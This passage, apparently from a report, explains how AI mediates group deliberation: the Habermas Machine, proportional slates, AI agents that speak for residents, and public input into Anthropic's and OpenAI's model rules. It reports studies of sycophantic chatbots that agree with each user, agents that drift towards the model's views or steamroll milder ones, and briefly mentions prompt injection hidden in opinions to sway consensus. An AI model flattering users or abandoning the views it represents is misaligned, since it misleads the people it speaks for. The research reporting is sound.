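position of group statement = (1 − w) × majority's position + w × minority's position

The minority made up 29% of a group on average. Its views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, matching its share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised ones. If the majority's position were scored +1 and the minority's −1, the revision would move the statement's score from 0.42 to 0.28. Dissenters evidently used their critiques, and the machine's revisions reflected them.

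Other results are less favourable to minorities. Outside raters thought the machine captured the majority's view better than human mediators did, but their ratings didn't differ significantly on whether the minority's view was included. People's own opinions also moved more towards the majority than the minority. And a position on a line doesn't show whether the text still includes the dissenters' reasons.

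Larger groups may be harder to represent. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers had language models summarise 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one of them about tariffs. Every model was worse at representing people who thought they held a minority opinion than at representing everyone else. The models wrote these summaries without elections or critiques, so the Habermas Machine might do better. Tessler and colleagues believe it could work for hundreds of people, but they tested it only on groups of up to five.

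An average weight of 0.36 doesn't protect any particular group, either. The Schulze method will pick a statement that a bare majority slightly prefers, however much everyone else hates it. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, therefore propose a guarantee called the *proportional veto core*. A coalition T of a group's n members can block a statement if they all prefer every statement in some set S to it, and

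share of all the statements that are in S > 1 − |T|/n

where |T| is the number of people in the coalition. One member of a group of five can block a statement if she prefers more than 80% of the alternatives to it. With 16 candidates, that means she can block her three least favourites. Two members together can block anything that they both rank below the same ten statements. A group can find a winner that nobody can block by having the members take turns to strike out three statements each, which leaves one.

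A language model can write endless statements, so Chooi and colleagues measure a set of statements by the probability that the model writes one of them, instead of by the set's share of all statements. They imagine a model that writes a neutral summary 99 times out of 100 and a statement insulting a minority once. If people see the neutral summaries as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the insult wins under the Schulze method. The veto would let even a small minority block it, because they prefer nearly everything else the model writes.

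But the guarantee depends on the model. If a model wrote mostly insults, the minority would need far more members to block one. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that voters must broadly accept the source of the statements. In their tests, which used opinions ChatGPT invented for imaginary people, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that a sizeable coalition could block. Language models that wrote consensus statements directly did well, but much less well when the researchers hadn't matched them to the population. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) proposes applying fairness even earlier, by treating the choice of each word as a public decision.

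### A slate of statements in proportion

Some groups have no single statement worth endorsing. For these groups, generative social choice produces a slate, a short list of statements that each fully express the view of one part of the group. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) sets out when such a slate is fair.

Suppose a slate has k statements for n people, and u_i(α) measures how well statement α captures person i's view. The slate satisfies *balanced justified representation* if it is possible to match each person i to one statement ω(i), with about n/k people per statement, so that no group S has a justified complaint. A group has one if all three of these conditions hold for some statement α and some level θ:

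- The group has at least n/k members.
- α would capture every member's view at least to the level θ, so u_i(α) ≥ θ for everyone in S.
- Every member's present statement falls short of that level, so u_i(ω(i)) < θ for everyone in S.

In the town, each statement in a slate of five would represent 20 people. Group A has enough people for two statements, with five left over. Group B has enough for one, with 15 left over, and Group C has exactly enough for one. The fifth statement has to represent the 20 people left over, five of whom most want housing and 15 of whom most want the park. If it only called for a park, the slate would still be fair by this definition, because five people are too few to have a justified complaint.

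Fish and colleagues' method does more for those five. In each round, it looks for the group of 20 people and the statement that make the group's least satisfied member as satisfied as possible. It adds that statement to the slate, sets those 20 people aside and repeats. Only 20 residents remain in the last round and all of them count, so the method would look for a statement that both sides could accept, such as one proposing a park with a few flats at one edge.

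A proof by contradiction shows that this method prevents justified complaints. Suppose a group had one, and consider the first of its members whom the method set aside. The whole group was still available when that round began, so the method could have chosen α and satisfied 20 people at least to the level θ. It chose the best statement it could find by that measure, so everyone it set aside in that round, including this member, must have reached θ, which means she has no justified complaint.

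This assumes a language model that can judge perfectly how well any statement captures anyone's view and write the best possible statement for a group. Fish and colleagues used GPT-4o, whose predictions of people's ratings were off by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6. When two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 87% of the time. It was poor at working out which people could agree with each other, so a clustering program grouped them and GPT-4o wrote a statement for each group.

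In August 2024, the researchers asked 100 Americans for their views on abortion and turned the replies into a slate of five statements. Three were clearly pro-choice, one was clearly pro-life, and the fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but support for allowing it in cases of special hardship. Another 100 Americans then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 of them to each one. The table compares this slate with one that GPT-4o wrote when simply given all the replies and asked for five statements.

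| Result | Proportional method | Simple request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| View captured "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 people | 78 people |
| View captured less than "well" | 1 person | 3 people |
| Average rating, from 0 to 6 | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Largest group that preferred a statement from the other slate, by the test above | 5 people | 9 people |

The researchers chose the matches that gave the highest ratings, which makes both slates look better. But the average rating across all ten statements was only 2.74, so people didn't approve of everything. The proportional method did slightly better on every measure, and neither slate came close to a justified complaint, which would require 20 people. A local dispute would be a harder test than a topic as widely discussed as abortion.

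Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also called *Generative Social Choice*, limit the total number of words and let the statements vary in length. With 100 words for 100 residents, Group A could have a statement of 45 words, Group B one of 35 and Group C one of 20, so nobody would be left over. The slate would reflect each group's size more exactly but lose the compromise between the five and the 15. A word limit also helps prevent false balance, because if nine people hold a view and one rejects it, the nine get 90% of the words.

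The sequel also analyzes the effect of errors by the language model. If its predictions are wrong by at most β levels, and the statements it writes fall short of the best by at most δ levels, the method can still rule out complaints in which people's present statements fall more than 2β + δ levels below θ. If both errors are one level, this margin is three levels on a six-level scale, which leaves little of the guarantee. No method can do better in the worst case, but the loss was much smaller when Boehmer and colleagues simulated random errors.

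The researchers tested their program, PROSE, on three sets of drug reviews and on comments from a Polis conversation about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. It had the highest average score on all four. For Bowling Green, it scored 3.54 out of 6, compared with 3.06 for a slate GPT-4o wrote after simply being given all the comments. But GPT-4o assigned the scores, not residents. The researchers used a different prompt for scoring, and its ratings agreed only loosely with PROSE's own predictions. That makes the test fairer, but it also means at least one of the two is a poor guide to what people think. On reviews of an obesity drug, a slate GPT-4o wrote without seeing any reviews scored 3.15 to PROSE's 3.39, a gap that could be due to chance.

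People can check a slate without trusting the model. Fish and colleagues suggest that participants vote on each other's statements alongside the slate, and that the organisers adopt the slate only if none of those statements gives a large enough group a justified complaint. A council could do this by adding one page to its survey.

### Consensus and visible disagreement

Five residents could all endorse the statement "The site should serve the whole town, with a fair balance of homes and green space" and still want different things built. Their approval scores would be high, but the council would know no more than before. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra makes a broader version of this objection, arguing that people who write to a machine in isolation aren't deliberating, because deliberation is a social process in which friction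 and emotion help people understand each other's values. The Habermas Machine's experiments measured agreement and endorsement, but not whether people came to respect or trust those they disagreed with, so participants may have agreed only on the wording.

Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this and reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a "settled disagreement". Their surveys are consistent with this reading. In 60% of rounds, people reported no change in their view, yet in 67% they said that the final group statement expressed their current perspective better than their own original opinion did. But people might also have preferred the group statement because it was longer and better written. Asking each member separately what the council should now build would help distinguish a real agreement from a vague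 one.

The Habermas Machine's name is disputed. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that a critic named Volpe argues Habermas never said deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) suggests another goal for disputes about values, *meta-consensus*, which is a shared understanding of why people disagree. For example, Groups A and B might both accept that the case for housing depends on whether local families would get the flats. They would still vote differently, but the council would know what to find out and what to promise. Scoring statements by approval doesn't reward them for including this kind of information.

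People may also endorse a machine's statement because they think machines are neutral. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises a letter in which Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg warn that participants' trust may come from misunderstanding how the system works, including how it ranks statements. Someone chose the Schulze method over a rule that gives minorities a veto, and few participants could have known there was a choice. A council that uses such a system should explain the rule in plain words before participants rank any statements.

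Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that AI should bring disagreement into the open. They are mainly concerned with chatbots that serve one person at a time. RLHF tends to make a model agree with whoever is talking to it, so a chatbot could praise housing to a member of Group A and the park to a member of Group B. Its answers would look pluralistic when added together, but neither resident would meet an opposing view. The authors want a chatbot to do three things:

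- **Scoping:** say that a view is one of several reasonable ones.
- **Signalling:** point out when the user's view conflicts with other reasonable views or with evidence.
- **Repair:** change its position only for a reason, such as a new argument, and not because the user insists.

Vishwarupe and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 198 cases and GPT-4o on 100. Both models often moved towards the user's view on contested questions and seldom gave good reasons. The test is small and both models are old. It also requires someone to judge which reasons are principled, and the researchers admit that people with different values may judge this differently. They want to add to methods that combine many people's views, not replace them. A council's chatbot could easily do the first two things by telling each resident what the other groups want and why.

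*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) distinguishes AI that discovers agreement among positions people have written from AI that generates consensus statements. Polis is an example of the first kind and the Habermas Machine of the second. The paper favours discovery. People often misjudge what others believe, and showing them the real spread of opinion can correct this without the AI arguing for anything.

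The line is less clear in practice, because Polis's designers decide how many clusters it can report and which statements people are likely to see, while the Habermas Machine's groups vote on its statements, criticise them and can see whether the revision is better. Letting people compare a generated statement with the words it came from is probably the more useful protection. The town could publish the statement that most residents endorse alongside a proportional slate of their differences and all the original comments. A resident who suspected that the shared statement left out a conflict could then look for it in the slate.

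*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) provides some evidence on the outcomes that Sætra found missing. It describes a system in which an AI interviewer collects people's personal experiences of a policy issue, and a display shows these experiences alongside predicted support for each policy. In a randomised experiment with 181 people, using the display increased trust, understanding of other people's perspectives and the belief that decisions were legitimate, even though every participant faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Group B's members might accept new housing more readily after hearing from a family that had been about to leave the town. However, a council could use the same display to win acceptance for a poor plan, because people can feel that a bad decision is legitimate.

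## AI agents that deliberate on people's behalf

Polis and the Habermas Machine still need residents to take part, if only by writing an opinion and ranking some drafts. Many will do that for a large empty site, but few will do it for parking rules, library hours and everything else a council decides in a year. An AI representative is an agent that speaks on behalf of a particular person or group. It interviews a resident about her views, then argues for her in a discussion with other people's agents, so she doesn't have to take part in the discussion herself.

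### From digital twins to Habermolt

César Hidalgo proposed an early version of such agents in 2018 under the name *augmented democracy*. In *Augmented Democracy*, he argues that direct democracy tends to fail because people lack time and attention, which better voting websites don't fix. Madrid let its residents decide how to spend €30 million in one round, yet only a few proposals ever received more than a few dozen votes. His solution was a *digital twin*, a program that predicts how a citizen would vote on each bill before parliament. Citizens would choose their twin's algorithm from an open marketplace, correct its mistakes and withdraw their data whenever they liked. Hidalgo wanted only unofficial, non-binding trials, and thought the technology of the time couldn't produce competent twins.

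Language models made the idea testable. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used 8,719 choices that 267 Brazilians made between policies from the 2022 presidential campaign. Models trained on half of the participants predicted the other half's choices correctly about 69–77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were usually more accurate than assuming that everyone backs their own side's policies. But the models were given only each new person's age, education, politics and similar facts, so they were predicting what someone like that person would choose. They were also more accurate for liberals and for people with a college education.

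Speaking for someone is harder than predicting their vote. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues define a good representative as one that leads the group to an outcome as good for each member as if she had taken part herself. They trained models to write critiques in place of the participants in an early version of the Habermas Machine's process, and predicted approval of the final statements fell little or not at all.

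This definition has a weakness, because it depends on how well the process responds to what people say. One participant feared that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad, but the smaller trained model wrote on this person's behalf that the draft "captures the nuances of the issue well". Replacing one critique made little difference to the final statement, whichever model wrote the replacement. Jarrett and colleagues think this is because the mediator ignores unusual critiques. A useless representative can therefore satisfy the definition if the mediator would have ignored the person's own critique too. The researchers built their agents for simulation and don't recommend them as substitutes for people in real decisions.

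*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website of the same name, launched in 2026, where agents stand in for people. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes, which the paper calls its memory. On a schedule the user sets, the agent looks through open discussions and joins those where it judges that it knows the user well enough. It writes an opinion for the user, may propose a group statement, and ranks all the proposed statements. The site then uses the Schulze method to pick a winner, and recalculates the result whenever someone joins or edits anything.

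By May 2026 the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 compared with 0.649. This comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions from memory opened with the same phrase. Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. The winning statements also tended to be vague. Two AI judges gave them averages of 1.5 and 2.2 out of 5 for how readily a policymaker could act on them.

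### The pluralistic agents study

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, reports the largest test so far, with two experiments on simulated people and one on real people. In the basic process, an agent asks a person for her views on a policy, then asks two follow-up questions. Five agents then discuss the policy, each sending one message per round, while another model, the Policy Writer, drafts and revises the text. An agent may say what its person would probably think of a proposal, but may not accept or reject it for her.

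In the first experiment, AI agents held 1,000 discussions about rules for AI swarms, which are large groups of AI agents working together. The agents agreed so quickly that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. The simulated people rated their own group's policy 4.65 out of 5 for representing them, and they rated policies from other groups 3.97. Most of the policies included an obvious rule, with 916 requiring human approval for some kinds of action. Anthis and colleagues highlight a more inventive idea, protecting agents that report wrongdoing by other agents, but only 35 policies included it. Agents could agree just as easily if a council let them write its plan in general terms.

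In each of the second experiment's 5,947 discussions, five agents had to divide a budget among four priorities, so giving more to one meant giving less to another. On privacy, for example, the priorities were consent, limits on government surveillance, less data collection, and people's ownership of their data. The researchers randomly varied six things, including the instructions that the simulated people gave their agents.

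Each person's influence score was 100 minus the total variation distance, in percentage points, between the budget that person wanted and the one the group adopted. Suppose one person wanted to split the money 40/30/20/10 and the group settled on 30/30/25/15. The group put 10% of the money somewhere she didn't want it, so her score is 90. A score of 100 means the group adopted exactly the budget she wanted.

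A high score doesn't prove that a person's agent achieved anything, because the others in the group may have wanted the same budget. In a second run of 6,000 discussions, which used only Google's Gemini models, people's preferred budgets scored 75.0 against their own group's result and 68.8 against the results of groups they weren't in. Having an agent in the discussion therefore added about six points. The table shows how much various changes added in that run. Its first two figures extend the measured trend across the full range of instructions.

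| Change | Added influence, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 |
| Least cooperative instead of most cooperative | 3.1 |
| Stating the preferred percentages | 2.5 |
| Stating exaggerated percentages | 2.1 |
| Speaking last in each round instead of first | 1.8 |
| Most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.3 |

Telling an agent to write at length thus had more than half the effect of having an agent there at all. The main experiment found significant effects of the same kinds, but the choice of model mattered more with models from five companies. Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did not differ significantly from one another. Exaggerating worked less well than stating honest figures. Whether an agent argued from logic or from personal stories made no significant difference in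 either run.

All of this influence passed through one Policy Writer model, and another model might give less weight to long messages. When five people have each already named a budget, taking the average is also a simpler way to treat them equally. To improve on the average, discussion would have to bring in facts or arguments that change what people want, and Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that their budget task is too simple to show whether it does.

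### What 68% of the gap means

The third experiment, which the researchers preregistered, involved 746 Americans. Each went through three processes in random order, on different topics:

- **Direct discussion:** she argued for herself in a group with four AI agents.
- **Pluralistic agents:** an agent interviewed her and spoke for her.
- **Single AI:** one model interviewed her and wrote the budget alone, also using four invented interviews.

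On a ten-point scale, participants gave direct discussion an average of 7.6, agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. The headline results are that agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness. The calculation is

share recovered = (agents − single AI) / (direct discussion − single AI)

so 0% would mean that agents were no better than the single AI, and 100% that they were as good as taking part. It doesn't mean that 68% of people were satisfied. The table applies the formula to each of the study's measures, with differences in standard deviations.

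| Measure | Agents above single AI | Direct discussion above single AI | Share recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Comparison of all three at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

Of the three satisfaction figures, 68% is the most favourable. For fairness, the remaining difference between agents and direct discussion was small enough to be chance. This result looks stronger, but it measures whether people felt the process was fair, and the second experiment showed that the same kind of process gives more influence to people who write more.

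The other discussants were simulated in all three processes. In "direct discussion", each participant therefore talked with four simulated discussants, and some found it hard to keep up. This lacked much of what people value in a meeting, such as hearing from a neighbour with something at stake. Agents might compare less well with a real meeting, or better if a few loud residents dominated it. Participants were evenly split when asked to compare agents with a discussion among humans, but nobody in the study had tried both.

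### Better prompts and better models

Compared with speaking for themselves, being represented appealed more to participants with less cooperative agents than to those with more cooperative ones. One person with a milder agent felt it had been "steamrolled". If people prefer pushy agents and pushy agents win more, companies that sell agents have a reason to make them pushier. Most participants (80%) were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

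The effect of instructions may depend on the setting. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents interviewed 69 employees and then traded their belongings for them. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect, but the choice of model did. Sellers with Claude Opus 4.5 got $2.68 more for the same item than sellers with the smaller Haiku 4.5, and buyers paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. People with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals 4.06 on a fairness scale where 4 was perfectly balanced, and people with the stronger model rated theirs 4.05.

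A council couldn't rely on complaints to reveal this kind of inequality. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, add that people can gain an advantage by running more agents, for example to flood a public consultation. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses proposals to guarantee everyone a basic service, or to let agents deal only with others of similar ability. A town could go further and give each resident one agent on the same model, with the same word limit and a rotating speaking order. It would also have to guard against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model inside an opinion. Gudiño-Rosero studies how such attacks can promote some views and suppress others when a model writes a group's consensus.

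### Drift towards the model's own views

Giving everyone the same model makes influence more equal but exposes them all to the same bias. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, had GPT-3.5 play a Republican and a Democrat. Where the model leaned to one side, the agent on the other side tended to give ground. GPT-3.5 is very old, but agents that use newer models also change position. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes debates among six agents, three on each side. In the GPT-6 Sol debates where agents changed sides, 47% had done so by the third round. That figure doesn't show which way they moved or why, and people change their minds in debates too. But when an agent representing someone changes sides, that person hasn't heard the arguments that came before the change.

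An agent can also represent someone poorly even when it argues for her views. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions they already favour. Zhang and colleagues found that most models lean towards secular and self-expressive values, so a devout resident would probably get a weaker advocate than her secular neighbour, even if both used the same model with the same instructions.

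Anthis and colleagues let an agent change the position it argues for if the discussion undermines the reasons of the person it represents, as long as it doesn't claim that she has changed her mind. This is sensible, but the agent must then judge when her reasons have failed. Bringing the objection back to her would be safer.

### Consent, correction and withdrawal

Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, accept that knowing what someone would prefer does not amount to a mandate to act for her. *Delegation Rights* (2026), on agents that act inside people's online accounts, argues that permission should be explicit, cover one task at a time and be easy to revoke, and that users should be able to see logs of what the agent did. Under that standard, a resident who lets an agent speak about the empty site hasn't agreed to let it speak about her children's school. Habermolt's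 automatic mode is less strict, because the agent chooses which discussions to join and the user may not know about most of them.

A right to correct an agent does little if nobody uses it. Habermolt's users can edit everything their agents write, and a weekly email shows them the action most likely to have misrepresented them, but only 8 of 91 users had ever revised an opinion. Correcting an agent's notes affects only future discussions, so users have to find and fix earlier opinions themselves. Low and Duys warn that an agent nobody corrects comes to reflect the company that built its model. They also suspect that few people check because little depends on the result. That may be right, but a council still shouldn't assume that users who make no corrections approve of what their agents wrote.

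Satisfaction is also a poor check. Participants in the pluralistic agents study generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately, but Anthropic's traders were content with worse deals. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) warns that helping to build an agent may lead people to trust it too much. It describes plans for a more direct test, in which the agent and its user separately answer the same survey questions. A council could run this test with a few questions before each discussion and withdraw any agent whose answers often differ from its user's.

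### Why people would rather take part

Most participants in the human experiment preferred speaking for themselves to both alternatives. Anthis and colleagues couldn't explain the difference with anything else they measured. How accurately people thought their agents had represented them accounted for almost none of it, so more accurate agents might not eliminate it. Some participants wrote that they had felt a loss of agency, and it is reasonable to want to speak for oneself even when someone else could say the same thing.

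People may also learn more by taking part in the discussion themselves. Participants' own budgets changed by an average of 15.4 points after direct discussion and 13.9 after their agents spoke for them. Some of that change is probably noise, since people seldom divide a budget the same way twice, and the study had no group that simply answered twice. The difference is small, but it fits Low and Duys's worry that people who send agents to argue for them will lose practice at arguing and compromising.

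Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to extend human participation, not replace it. They think agents would be most useful for technical subjects, or for decisions that depend on information a company or government can't make public, though they tested neither. For the empty site, 100 residents can meet in a hall and speak for themselves. Agents make more sense for the parking rules, because usually nobody comes to discuss them. Even then, the council could send each resident her agent's position and the draft decision before it votes.

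## Writing public input into the rules a model follows

An agent that argues about parking for a resident follows both the instructions she gives in her interview and those of the company that trained the model. The company has already decided how cautious, frank or neutral the agent should be. Companies set out many of these decisions in a *behaviour document*, a set of principles that they train a model to follow. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. Changing one sentence in either can change the answers that millions of people receive.

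Developers use the document to train the model. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model writes two answers to a prompt, and a model then chooses between them using a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Developers train on these choices much as they train on people's choices in RLHF. The people who write the principles therefore influence a vast number of comparisons without having to make any themselves.

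### A constitution by 1,002 Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried letting the public write the principles. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the process:

1. **Recruit.** A survey company found 1,002 American adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.
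2. **Propose and vote.** Participants used a version of Polis that made them vote on 30 statements before adding their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each.
3. **Moderate.** The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive statements, which left 275. They also removed requests that a constitution can't fulfil, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".
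4. **Select.** Polis sorted the participants into two clusters. The researchers ranked the statements by Polis's score for approval across clusters and kept the highest-scoring ones until they had 95 distinct ideas.
5. **Merge and reword.** Three people combined similar statements by hand. The researchers then turned each one into an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became the principle about choosing the most respectful response.
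6. **Train.** Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own, keeping the other data and settings the same.

The fourth step had a demanding cut-off, a score of 0.723. A statement supported by 90% of one cluster and 80% of the other would have scored 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, and missed it. The researchers stopped at 95 ideas because Anthropic's constitution contained 95, and they thought training was more likely to work with a document of similar length. That makes for a clean comparison between the two models, but it is an odd way to decide how much the public may say, because a longer constitution from Anthropic would have let in more of the public's ideas.

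Votes decided which ideas entered the constitution but not how much each one counted. Participants also did not say what should happen when two principles conflict, such as honesty and friendliness. Huang and colleagues left those trade-offs to the model and acknowledge that these decisions need much more human input.

### What the public's constitution changed

About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behaviour, while Anthropic's more often listed behaviour to avoid.

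The two models performed about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The public's model scored 72.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the other scored 72.4%. On school mathematics, they scored 85.6% and 85.2%. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. Their ratings put the models 22 points apart on a scale of harm, so one would win about 53% of direct comparisons. The paper labels this scale "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better.

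The most striking result is that the public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of BBQ, which tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer. The drop was comparatively large for disability. Only the constitutions differed, so they probably caused the reduction. This doesn't show that public authorship reduces bias, because the constitutions also differed in how much they repeated themselves. Anthropic's used the word "harmless" six times, while the researchers had carefully removed repetition from the public's. A model also does well on BBQ by declining to guess, and the public's model seems to have declined more often when asked for political opinions.

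Because of that reluctance, the model trained on Americans' principles matched Americans' political opinions on OpinionQA less closely than the other model did. The gap was two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. This needn't be a failure, because people who ask for an impartial chatbot may not want one that shares their politics.

Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution, but some answers differed as the constitutions would suggest. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained at length why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

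### OpenAI compares its rules with a crowd's choices

OpenAI started with a finished document, its Model Spec, and looked for places where people disagreed with it. Its Collective Alignment team grew out of a grant programme for experiments with public input, according to OODA Loop. By February 2025 the company had run pilot studies with about 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) says the early results informed some changes but doesn't specify them.

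OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports the larger exercise that followed in August. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might want different answers, and explained the rankings. Participants also rated criteria for a good answer and could add their own, but they did not read the Model Spec itself.

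OpenAI then gave the Model Spec to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and told it to rank the same answers according to the document. This "Model Spec Ranker" agreed with participants about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement is weaker support for the Model Spec than it sounds. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker's earlier training included human preference data, which probably influenced how it read the document. It might have agreed with participants nearly as often without the Model Spec. Having the same model rank the answers without the document would have shown how much the document added to the agreement.

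OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed edits:

- **Automated.** A reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed changes to the Model Spec. The ranker then ranked the answers again under the changed text, and the proposal survived if agreement with participants rose.
- **Human first.** A researcher read participants' responses and wrote proposals. A reasoning model then judged whether people's written explanations supported each proposal, contradicted it or had no bearing on it.

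The automated method can handle far more responses, but it tests each edit by how the ranker interprets the text, so different edits might work better with another model. It also missed things. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent, but the automated method did not.

### What OpenAI accepted and refused

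Staff then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, planned products and risks that the survey couldn't show. OpenAI distinguishes clarifications, which express an existing principle better, from changes to the principles themselves. It also warns that changes to rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy are less likely to succeed.

One change it adopted clarified the rule on political persuasion. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary, gives the old and new wording. The old text allowed "general" persuasive content that didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The new text allows persuasive content for a broad or unspecified audience on the same condition, whichever politician, party or topic it concerns. A resident could therefore ask for a leaflet urging the whole town to back the park.

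Many participants wanted the model to tailor political content to particular audiences. OpenAI refused because someone could use this to target individuals on a huge scale. A large share of participants also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said it agreed in principle but postponed the change until it had done more research and product work on safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account of both decisions.

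The reason for refusing tailored persuasion seems sound. Participants judged one answer to one user. A single leaflet aimed at pensioners looks harmless, but the danger comes from a million of them, which participants didn't have to consider. Similarly, OpenAI notes that participants didn't weigh erotica against children's safety or emotional dependence. In Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026), the analyst Jessica Ji describes mounting public pressure over child safety and mental health after OpenAI announced plans to allow adult content. This pressure opposed the view that participants had expressed in the survey, and the company had backed away from its plans by March 2026.

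But OpenAI never showed participants its reasons or its final wording. It admits that its interpretation may not match what they meant, and that such a heavily automated process may not seem legitimate. In a second round, it could have shown them the proposed text and the argument about mass targeting, then asked whether they still disagreed.

### From a survey to a scoring guide

OpenAI did return to many of the same people for a different purpose. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, turned the criteria from the survey into scoring guides for 986 prompts. Participants had rated each criterion from −10, meaning that a model should avoid it, to +10. The full guides keep about 15 criteria per prompt, including contradictory ones. In a full guide, a criterion's weight is

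weight = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

A criterion that 16 people rate at 8 on average has a weight of 16. A criterion that someone wrote herself was rated only by her, so a rating of 8 gives it a weight of 8. Multiplying the average rating by the fourth root of the number of raters gives a single rater far more influence than multiplying by the number itself would.

A shorter version of the guide keeps up to four highly rated criteria that are meant to be compatible, and it tends to omit views raised by only one participant. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full guide includes both a request for relevant Islamic context and a request to avoid religious commentary, while the short guide includes neither. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

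To test the guides, the researchers had 982 people, 685 from the original survey and 297 new ones, rank fresh answers to 140 prompts. Individual participants, both old and new, preferred the answer with the higher score a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the group's average ranking more often, on about 75% of pairs, because an average is easier to predict than one person's preference. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 models generally met two of the four criteria in the short guides. Unlike a ranking, the guides show which criteria a model missed, so people who disagree with a criterion can remove it and see whether the result changes.

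### The Model Spec in 2026

Public input still enters a process that the company controls. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change and that staff from many departments approve the final text. Public feedback is one source of changes, alongside problems found in testing, new policies and new products. OpenAI also released test scenarios that check whether models follow the Model Spec, but these can't show whether the document itself matches what people want.

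On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company revised the document because more capable models need to exercise judgment where their instructions run out. Under the division of responsibility reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the document and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and developers. Communities have no separate role in this division. OpenAI has said that its current models don't yet fully follow the new text, as 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

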